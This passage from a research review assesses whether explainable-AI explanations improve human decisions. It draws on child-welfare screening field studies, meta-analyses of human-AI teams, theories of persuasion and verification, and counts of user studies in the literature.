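The paper also lists eight uses of explanations and the criterion each organisation used to compare methods. Three of the explanations were for loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and all three organisations used completeness, meaning that the features' contributions add up to the model's output. The other five also used computed measures, and none of the eight criteria measured how well people did their jobs with the explanation.

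These interviews are now seven years old and were mainly with executives, engineers and researchers, so their evidence about loan officers is second-hand.

The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they used an explanation method. Half intended the explanations for experts in another field, and 29.4% for non-experts. Of the respondents, 70.6% worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry, so many of these projects may never have been deployed. The results therefore only tentatively suggest that explanations now reach more people outside engineering teams.

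Most respondents said the method had helped, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. However, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing workflow. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, only four people (11.8%) reported running a user study, though others may have run one for a different purpose.

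People can sometimes know that an explanation helped without a formal evaluation, as when an engineer uses a heatmap to find a bug and then fixes it. But 58.8% of survey respondents wanted to enhance trust, and even wrong explanations can do that. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

### A risk score without reasons

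Child welfare offices provide a much closer view of people working with a model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on the child abuse hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. It uses hundreds of facts from public records to give each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation must override the tool and give written reasons.

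For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at a county child welfare agency. The agency's screening tool showed them a score or a message that investigation was mandatory, but no explanation. The county had published documentation about the model but deliberately told the workers little, because the model's designers feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

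The workers therefore made up their own explanations. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and ran the tool with a relative left out to see how much the score changed. After years they had a fair idea of which features mattered, but they were still wrong about some. Several believed that every additional person in a report raised the score, although additional children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then added two new ones to a case and saw the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and such experiences made some workers distrust the tool.

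The designers had some reason to fear manipulation. One worker, who thought the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations when this seemed likely to raise it unfairly. Secrecy hadn't prevented this, but listing the most important features might make it easier. The experiments with doctors and fraud analysts could not have detected such a drawback, because their participants could not change the model's inputs.

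Workers wanted to know the main factors behind a score, which family members had contributed to it, and how it would change if some fact were different. These details were useful because workers often had information that was missing from the model's inputs. For example, repeated reports about a family raise the score, but a screener may learn on the phone that two parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. If the tool showed that the high score came from those reports, the screener could safely give it less weight. In many experiments, participants have little information about the case beyond the model's inputs, which removes one of the main ways an explanation could help.

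Workers could also correct the tool without an explanation. Kawakami and colleagues cite an analysis of Allegheny's records by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that workers could recognise and override erroneous scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that workers also reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. GroupLens' 2022 post of the same title quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. Workers evidently relied a good deal on their knowledge of the families to make these corrections, though an explanation might have helped them do so more often.

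Workers sometimes followed a score they thought was wrong because they worried about how an override would look. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and several workers felt pressure not to do it too often. An experimenter who saw only their decisions would call this over-reliance and might try to correct it with a better explanation, even though these workers did not trust the score too much.

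An explanation might still help them justify their decisions to other people. The caseworkers who carry out the investigations don't see the score, and some had complained to a supervisor about being sent to cases that seemed harmless. Four workers wanted the tool to help them justify their decisions to the people affected. None of the trials with clinicians or fraud analysts measured whether explanations help with this.

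Workers also disagreed about whether the tool was predicting the right thing. They were deciding whether a child was safe now, while the score estimated risk over the next two years. Some considered the longer-term risk a useful addition, and others thought it should play no part in their decision. Even an accurate list of the features behind the score can't resolve that disagreement.

### Reasons beside the score

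For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. They first watched the staff work without it. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, which leaves little time to study an explanation. They used most of that time to go over the details of the case and weigh what made abuse more or less likely, and decided after a minute or two of discussion.

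In a simulated session, three teams then each judged seven to nine past cases with the model's score but no explanation. When the score contradicted their intuition, they tended to ignore it, although one team took another look at a family's history because of a high score. One team wished they knew how the model had arrived at its score.

The researchers showed the staff mock-ups of five kinds of explanation. The staff liked a list of factors with their SHAP contributions, but objected to an explanation that showed similar past cases. They said that judging a family by what had happened to others could lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, so the researchers left similar cases out of the formal study. In the experiment with plates of food, similar examples had been the better explanation for catching the AI's mistakes, but that result would have been a poor guide here because the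 staff considered this kind of reasoning improper.

For the formal study, 13 screeners judged cases that combined real allegations with artificial records. They completed 73 analyses and said after each one which explanations had been helpful:

| Explanation | Share of analyses in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors that raised or lowered this score | 91.8% |
| Typical factors and outcomes for past cases with a given score | 20.5% |
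| A tool for changing a fact and seeing the new score | 16.4% |
| Overall importance of each factor in the model | 0% |

The list of factors probably also benefited from being the page that opened by default. The low rating for the tool that let screeners change a fact is surprising, since the Allegheny workers had improvised the same thing. But the Allegheny workers had no list of factors, and Zytek and colleagues suggest that the list had already given the Colorado screeners much of the same information. So the Allegheny workers who asked for this feature might have been content with something simpler.

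The screeners' comments are more informative than the ratings. The model was a linear formula, a type researchers usually consider interpretable, but its explanations could still be baffling. One screener saw that two parents' missing birth dates had lowered the score and could not understand why missing dates would protect a child. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age groups, so an explanation might give great weight to the group and none to the number. The researchers merged such duplicates, initially showed ten factors instead of more than 400, and replaced labels such as "child has siblings: false" with ordinary statements. Rewording a label can determine whether a busy person understands an explanation, even though it does not change a faithfulness score.

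Screeners gave 41 reasons for trusting the model at least moderately. The most common, given ten times, was that the score agreed with their own judgement. This kind of trust is not very useful, because people trust the model most when its score matches what they already think. Another five reasons concerned the number of factors on the list, such as "very few risk factors", which doesn't show how much each factor counts.

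Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that the screeners used explanations to correct the model's reasoning. Screeners tended to disregard the model altogether when they thought it was wrong about a case. They wanted the explanation to tell them something about the family's case rather than about the model. The list may have been popular because it summarized a long record, reminding screeners of an earlier referral or removal. If so, a short list of important facts chosen without the model might have been just as helpful, but the study did not include one for comparison.

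It also can't show whether any of the explanations improved decisions. The records were artificial, so there were no real outcomes to check the screeners' answers against, and the screeners gave the ratings themselves. The fraud analysts also valued the information in their explanations, but did not make measurably better decisions with it.

### Measuring the effect in live use

Watching people use an explanation at work does not show what they would have done without it. Comparing the cases in which they opened it with those in which they did not doesn't solve this, because people choose when to look. Suppose screeners open an explanation only when a score surprises them. In 80 unsurprising cases they don't open it, and they are right 90% of the time. In the other 20 they open it and are right 60% of the time, but would have been right 50% of the time without it. The office would record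 60% accuracy with explanations and 90% without them, so explanations would seem to make decisions much less accurate, even though they raised accuracy by ten percentage points in the cases where screeners used them.

Observation is also slow. In Allegheny, Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions. This was enough to learn how people think about the score, but not to estimate how often they are wrong.

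None of these field studies compared a system with and without its explanations. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, but it varied workers' access to an algorithm's risk score rather than to an explanation. Access to the score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations among children with low risk scores. This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that workers reduced the disparities in an algorithm's recommendations, because the studies make different comparisons. *Better Together* compares workers who have the algorithm with workers who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with the algorithm's recommendations. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an explanation.

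To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the score, a trial would have to give every worker the score but only some of them the explanations. This would be hard in Allegheny because workers sit close together and discuss their cases, so anyone who saw the explanations would soon pass them on. Giving each worker explanations for a random half of their cases would not solve the problem, since they would learn how the model works from that half and apply it to the rest. The experimenters could instead give explanations to only some offices, but they would then need many offices.

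Researchers would have trouble finding out which decisions about whether to investigate were right. According to Zytek and colleagues, US agencies received 4.3 million reports of possible child abuse in 2018 and investigated 56% of them. In the rest, nobody checked whether the child was in danger. Researchers could look for later reports about the same children, but if later abuse went unreported, the decision not to investigate would still count as correct.

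## Pooled results and theories of when explanations help

A single trial estimates the effect of one explanation on one task, and none of the field studies produced such an estimate. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into an average effect, which can reveal a benefit too small for any one of them to detect. It also shows how much the results vary, and researchers have proposed several theories to account for that variation.

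### Average effects

Experiments measure performance in different units, so meta-analyses convert each result to a standardised difference. If $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores in two arms and $s$ is the standard deviation of people's scores, then

$$g=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

apart from a small correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

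Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found 393 articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, of which nine met all their criteria. People who saw an AI's output with an explanation did much better than people without AI ($g$ = 0.59), but hardly better than people who saw the output alone ($g$ = 0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the output and explanation together would add about six points, and the explanation would account for less than one of them.

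*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), one of the nine articles, included a group that saw predictions without explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without this group, they would have attributed the benefit of the predictions to the explanations.

The average effect is near zero, but Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to +0.74. Some explanations may therefore help a good deal, and others may do real harm.

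*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that about half of the results came from systems with explanations, and that the explanations made no significant difference to the quality of decisions.

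A more recent meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved task performance slightly on average compared with AI output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this average may be too high. The type of explanation (feature attribution, similar cases or counterfactuals) made no significant difference.

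These analyses mostly cover classification models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Average $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and explanation, against output alone | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | +0.07 | −0.15 to +0.30 |
| Output and explanation, against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | +0.59 | +0.39 to +0.79 |
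| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | +0.53 | +0.45 to +0.61 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

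In the 2026 analysis, people also gained more from AI in experiments where the AI's output came with explanations (p = 0.002). But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or more suitable tasks. The gain is also measured against working without AI, so it doesn't isolate what the explanations added. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of characteristics they examined.

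### Participants and outcomes

The best estimate of the incremental effect, 0.07, comes from only six of the nine articles and 999 observations. In those experiments, people predicted incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, estimated the fat content of food, identified toxic comments and dog breeds, and made decisions about diabetes. Judging by these tasks, nearly all participants were probably lay people, although two tasks resemble professional work.

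The selection criteria also made studies with experts less likely to be included. Schemmer and colleagues excluded experiments in which the same people took part in several arms, because practice could distort the results. Researchers who can recruit only a few experts usually have to use that design, and both fraud experiments did.

The effect of this on the average is unclear. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through crowdwork websites gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), so experiments with crowdworkers may underestimate what others would gain. However, that result is for AI assistance as a whole, and experts might gain less from an explanation because they already know the information in it.

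Most user studies don't measure decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted 97 papers by what they measured. Thirty-one measured trust, while only 20 measured how well people and AI performed together. Many measured understanding, and others measured usability, such as workload or satisfaction.

Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. Effects on trust and usability were also mixed, and explanations did not make systems seem fairer. A review that counted every favourable outcome equally would therefore make explanations look more useful for decisions than they are.

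### Persuasion

One theory of why results differ comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Participants classified book and beer reviews as positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

This would explain why the same explanation can look good in one experiment and bad in another. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the AI is right on a share $q$ of them. If an explanation makes people follow right answers more often by $r$ percentage points and wrong answers more often by $w$, their accuracy changes by

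$$qr-(1-q)w$$

A purely persuasive explanation raises both by the same amount $d$, so the change becomes $(2q-1)d$. If $d$ is 10 points, people gain eight points when the AI is right 90% of the time, gain nothing when it is right half of the time, and lose four points when it is right 30% of the time. The explanation hasn't helped them tell right answers from wrong ones in any of these cases.

The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' trial fit this account fairly well, but the factory workers don't, because heatmaps also reduced how often they followed the AI's wrong answers. So explanations often persuade people, but that isn't their only effect.

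The control group in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's confidence in its answer. This is a demanding comparison because confidence already gives people a clue about when to doubt the AI. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence as a type of explanation, so their comparison of explanations with the AI's output alone did not include this experiment.

### Verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people check whether the AI's answer is correct. In its main example, an AI says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people can check the answer only by solving the maze themselves. If the AI draws a path, they can quickly follow it to see whether it crosses a wall.

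Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to that exit, people can't tell whether another exit is nearer without seeing the shortest path to each. Even in the original maze, a path that crosses a wall is wrong, but it doesn't rule out another way out.

The same type of explanation can also be useful for one task and useless for another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence naming Ulm in a trusted source settles the question. In a film review, highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't show whether the review is positive overall, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

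Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of a model's reasoning seldom help people verify its answer. The model may be wrong for a plausible reason, so nothing looks suspicious. It may also be right for a bad reason. People may then reject a correct answer, and whether or not they do, they must solve the problem themselves.

Perfect verification would be very valuable. If people recognise every correct answer from the AI and otherwise rely on their own judgement, their accuracy is

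$$a+(1-a)h$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ is their own on the cases the AI gets wrong. In an example by Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time still raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. A merely persuasive explanation from such an AI would be disastrous.

To support the theory, they list 29 combinations of an experiment and a task, and record whether people with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation was judged to let people verify the AI's answer. They also did in three of the other 24, but in those three, people shown only the AI's answers and confidence scores had outperformed both as well.

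This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already available. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, they list only feature importance for the experiment with plates of food, but people also saw photographs of similar plates, which sometimes exposed the AI's mistakes.

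Their standard for success is also stricter than a positive incremental effect. The food experiment counts as a failure because people with explanations did not quite match the AI alone, even though the explanations raised their accuracy by six points. Beating the AI matters if it could do the job unsupervised, but the six-point gain would still be useful where the law requires a human to make the decision.

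The trials with professionals give the theory some further support. Factory workers did slightly better than the AI alone when they had heatmaps they could easily check. The explanations given to psychiatrists were harder to check and did not reliably improve their choices.

### A quiz game with novices and experts

An explanation that one person can verify may be useless to someone who knows less. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave the same explanations to novices and experts in Quizbowl, a trivia game played by thousands of students. The question appears word by word, starting with the hardest clues. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, but they gain ten points if right and lose five if wrong, so they have to judge whether they know enough yet.

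A computer suggested answers and updated them every four words. The interface could show three kinds of help:

- **Guesses:** the computer's ten best answers, with a score for each.
- **Evidence:** passages from the old quiz questions or Wikipedia pages that best matched the question.
- **Highlights:** the words in the question that had led to the computer's top answer.

Feng and Boyd-Graber turned each kind of explanation on or off at random for every question, which made eight combinations. Their analysis covers 30 experts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices from Mechanical Turk, who answered 600.

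The evidence is a good example of an explanation that lets people verify an answer. One question described an essay by someone who refused to pay a tax supporting the Mexican-American War. The computer showed a passage about Thoreau refusing to pay his poll tax because he opposed that war, which a player could match with the clues. Three experts who saw the evidence gave the right answer, *Civil Disobedience*, before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the evidence answered correctly before 72% of it had appeared.

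The evidence could also lead people to reject a correct answer. When the computer suggested Copernicus, it showed a passage saying that the preface to his book was "not actually by him". This matched the question, which asked for the author of a book with a preface by someone else. Three experts still rejected the answer, perhaps because they noticed the "not" and had no time to work out what it referred to.

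Both groups benefited from evidence and highlights, but experts gained most from highlights and novices from evidence. Showing both together helped experts further, but not novices. Without help, novices interrupted much later than experts, but with help the two groups interrupted at about the same point, even though novices were less accurate. Novices had become bolder without getting much better at recognising wrong suggestions, which experts were better at ignoring.

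This supports the idea of verification but suggests that verification depends on the person as much as on the explanation. The novices' behaviour also resembles the persuasion that Bansal and colleagues found. However, knowledge may not be the only reason the two groups differed, because experts competed against each other and could win prizes for finishing the question set, while novices played alone for pay.

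The experiment is also weaker evidence for explanations than it first appears, because the baseline was playing without any help from the computer and the evidence panel named the computer's top answer. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the answer. Fok and Weld count the experiment among their five successes, but it isn't clear what the computer would score alone, since it suggested answers without deciding when to interrupt.

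### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiment on which Fok and Weld draw, explain this by comparing costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the idea is that people check an answer when

$$p\,b>c$$

where $p$ is how likely they think the AI is to be wrong, $b$ is what they gain by catching an error, and $c$ is the cost of checking. If catching an error is worth $5 and the AI seems to be wrong one time in ten, a check is worth 50 cents on average. People would make a check that costs 30 cents' worth of effort, but not one that costs a dollar. A drawn path through a maze helps because it lowers $c$.

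*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful, though unplanned, test. In the study, 283 online participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw which facts had mattered most, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

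In the second round of the experiment, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously, but participants were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory study. The instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed, so reading the explanation would not have improved their answers.

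The timings also fit the cost-benefit theory. Participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. They apparently saved their effort for cases where the explanation might change their answer.

Compared with no explanation, participants took about three times as long with bar charts and four times as long with text, and were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But the extra time did not make them much better at judging the AI. Text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5. If 36% of people switched without an explanation, that would roughly double the share, to 79%. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 22.

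Among people who saw text explanations, those without experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Those with experience of AI switched less often and were somewhat more discriminating, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

These comparisons are exploratory, and the groups differed in more than their explanations. The text and bar charts came in the second round, which used a real model, while the first round used scripted suggestions. Still, the results reveal a gap in the cost-benefit theory. It predicts when people will look at an explanation, but looking helps only if the explanation contains information that can answer the question, and a list of the facts a model used doesn't show whether a student will graduate.

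### The most an explanation could add

An explanation may also fail because the task leaves little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues propose calculating how much room there is before running a user study, by working out how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information.

In an invented example that uses their scoring rule for biopsies, 40 of 100 patients are ill. A biopsy scores 1 point if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5. The X-rays look suspicious for 50 patients, of whom 35 are ill, and clear for the other 50, of whom 5 are ill.

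1. **Without information about individual patients,** the best policy is to do no biopsies, which scores 50 points. Doing a biopsy on everyone would score 40.
2. **An ideal decision-maker** sees the X-rays and knows these rates. A biopsy is worth 0.7 points on average for a suspicious X-ray and 0.1 for a clear one, so the ideal decision-maker does biopsies only on the first 50 patients. This scores 35 + 25 = 60 points.
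3. **Real doctors** see the X-rays and a model's output but misjudge some cases. Suppose they do biopsies on 40 patients with suspicious X-rays and 10 with clear ones, and 29 of these patients are ill. They score 29 + 25 = 54 points.

An explanation can therefore add at most six points to the doctors' score. If they score 57 with it in a trial, the explanation has produced half of the possible gain. If they had scored 59 without it, even a perfect explanation could add only one point, and a trial would need very many cases to detect the difference.

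In general, if $x$ is the information about a case, $s$ the true state, $a$ the action and $u(a,s)$ the score, the ideal decision-maker's average score with and without information about individual cases is

$$R_X=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

In the example, these are 0.60 and 0.50 points per patient. The difference, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, measures how much the information about individual cases matters for the task. If it is close to zero, the task is a poor test of explanations.

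The ideal decision-maker does not benefit from an explanation, because a program computes it from the case and the model's output, so it can't add any information about the case. This argument assumes that the decision-maker sees all of the model's inputs. A child welfare worker who doesn't have time to read hundreds of records could learn a new fact from an explanation. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman writes that explanations can also help because real people don't extract everything from the case by themselves.

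Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews, which they were bad at without help. Their accuracy rose by 10 points when they saw heatmaps of important words and by 8 when they saw similar reviews. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book and beer reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Those explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit.

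This claim is too strong because they made the calculation after the results were known. The quantity they cite also measures only what the explanation reveals by itself. They say an explanation can help people learn more from the review, so a value near zero does not rule out a benefit.

The hotel experiment also shows why the bound can't replace a placebo arm. There was plenty of room for improvement, and the real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the content of the explanation.

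Estimating the bound can be difficult too. Every X-ray or review is unique, so a simple calculation would give the ideal decision-maker a perfect score for memorizing the cases. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the result on new ones, but if the groups are too coarse, the estimated bound will be too low. People may also know something that is missing from the data, in which case the ideal decision-maker can also use the decisions they made without explanations.

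Guo and colleagues also use the framework to argue, against Fok and Weld, that an explanation can be useful without letting people verify an answer, because it can help them make better use of what they know. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong wouldn't let a doctor verify any particular answer, but it could lead the doctor to rely more on the X-ray. This is a fair objection to treating verification as a requirement, but it fits less well with the experiments in which explanations could have helped in this way. In the trial with a biased model, for example, clinicians could have used the heatmaps to discount the model's predictions but mostly did not.

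## How rare application-grounded studies are, and why

Theories of when explanations help draw mostly on experiments with lay people, because few researchers have tested explanations on professionals doing their own work. It is hard to say how few, because published figures for the share of explainable AI papers with any kind of user study range from 0.7% to 22%, and only one of the three main counts separates studies with experts from the rest.

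### Why the counts differ

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 also had a phrase like "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback" in the title or abstract. They reviewed those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

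This calculation assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers had a user study, but nobody checked them. The search terms also omit "user study" and "participants", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 radiologists" would not match. The 0.7% is a minimum, and probably far too low. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers with user studies at just nine venues. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%.

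Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have included a test of their explanations with people. This is a fair defence of their general point, but 7% is much higher than "fewer than 1%".

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched 12 leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles with words like "explain" or "interpret", and kept the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively, 33% offered only selected examples, and 22% had a user study. The reviewers read the papers rather than just the abstracts, but they skipped the appendices, so they may have missed a few user studies.

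The most recent count is by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who analysed 617 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They say the papers are from 2023 and 2024, but their detailed ICLR results cover 2024 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to have run a user study.

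To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered the questions themselves for 25 random pairs of a paper and a question. They agreed with the model on 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. The sample probably included the question about user studies only once or twice, and 88% agreement would not be good enough for something this rare. If no paper had a user study and the model misjudged 12% of papers on that question, it would report user studies in 12% of papers. The model reported user studies in 9% to 11% of papers at each of the six conferences, but a consistent mistake would also produce similar rates.

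| Count | Papers | Any user study | User study with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, at 12 conferences | 22% | about 5% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine learning conferences | 11% | not counted |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in a general database | at least 0.7% | not counted |

The gap between 22% and 11% may reflect the choice of conferences rather than a decline in user studies. Nauta and colleagues included vision and language conferences, where user studies may be more common. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to CVPR and ACL, the main conferences in those fields, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of papers. These figures are rough, since the published percentages fit counts of only 5 in 26 and 11 in 56. Nauta and colleagues also found that the share of papers with user studies had stayed near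 20% for several years, while fewer papers relied on examples alone.

At the large AI conferences, between one in ten and one in five papers on explanations include some kind of test with people. The share is higher in human-computer interaction, a field that Moshkovitz and colleagues left out. The share may well be lower across the whole literature, since the pool that Suh and colleagues assembled probably includes many papers that just apply an existing method to a new dataset.

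### Studies with experts

A user study in these counts can be anything from a clinical trial to a questionnaire filled in by a few students. Nauta and colleagues are the only ones who recorded which studies used domain experts in a real application, and they give the figure as 23%. This is a share of the papers with a user study, not of all 312 papers. (It could hardly be a share of all the papers, because then more papers would have run studies with experts than had run studies at all.) The share of all papers is therefore

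$$0.22\times 0.23\approx 0.05$$

or about 16 of the 312.

This 5% may overstate how many papers tested whether an explanation helps. Nauta and colleagues checked who took part and in what setting, so a study could probably qualify if experts only rated the explanations, even if it never compared how they did their job with and without them.

The figure also leaves out some application-grounded studies because it covers only AI conference papers that introduced a method. Neither of the fraud experiments introduced one, and Jabbour and colleagues published their trial with clinicians in a medical journal.

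If the same 23% applied to the user studies that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, experts would have taken part in about 2.5% of the papers, or roughly 15. This is only a guess, since the share could have changed.

The number of studies matters more than the percentage for filling in Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix of tasks and methods. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations into 14 types, such as heatmaps, decision trees and text. Sixteen studies would give little more than one result per type, which is too few to compare tasks as well.

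### The quality of the user studies

Many existing studies can't show whether an explanation is useful. The anaesthesia study, for example, lacked the necessary baseline. Pičulin and colleagues conclude from 607 papers that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. They also find that the participants and settings are usually unlike those in real use.

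Suh and colleagues found more basic problems in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many used college students, even for systems meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts, while others used only two or three experts. In many of the papers, participants only said whether they found a method explainable, or chose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

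Comparing an explanation method with no explanation can also be too easy a test. The 2025 paper *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will leave people more satisfied than none. If so, a gain in satisfaction is little evidence for any particular method. Comparing the method with placebo explanations would be a stronger test.

These weaknesses make it hard to combine results. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, blame the rapid adoption of user studies before clear guidelines existed. They say that researchers often reuse questionable study designs, and that the findings are hard to compare and may not hold outside the experiment. The share of method papers with a sound application-grounded study is therefore probably well below 5%.

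### Possible reasons for the shortage

The usual explanation is that these studies are slow and expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies for this reason, but their evidence is anecdotal. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) makes the same point about medical systems, and adds that researchers therefore tend not to run such studies until they have a late prototype. A paper that introduces a new method usually comes long before that stage.

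Studies with experts are expensive. A larger fraud experiment, for example, would take an estimated 280 hours. But cost doesn't explain why most papers lack even a study with lay people, since Colin and colleagues could test a heatmap method for about $50 per task. User studies are more common in human-computer interaction, where participants presumably cost just as much. Researchers in that field have different training and ask different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that whether researchers run user studies also depends on what their field expects.

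Experts are often hard to recruit. The fraud experiments relied on three analysts, and Suh and colleagues found several studies with equally few experts. But the difficulty varies a lot between professions, and some trials with clinicians had more than a hundred participants. A researcher working on chest X-rays can find participants given enough money and effort, but one who wants to help a small team of specialists may never have enough.

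Ethics approval and conference deadlines could also discourage user studies, but none of these papers measures their effect. Experiments on people often need approval from an ethics board, which isn't needed to compute a deletion score. A researcher with a new method and three months until a deadline can finish the computed tests but perhaps not a trial. If deadlines were a major obstacle, user studies should be more common in journals, which usually accept submissions all year, than at conferences. Jabbour and colleagues published in a journal, but this is weak evidence because medical researchers would probably have done so anyway.

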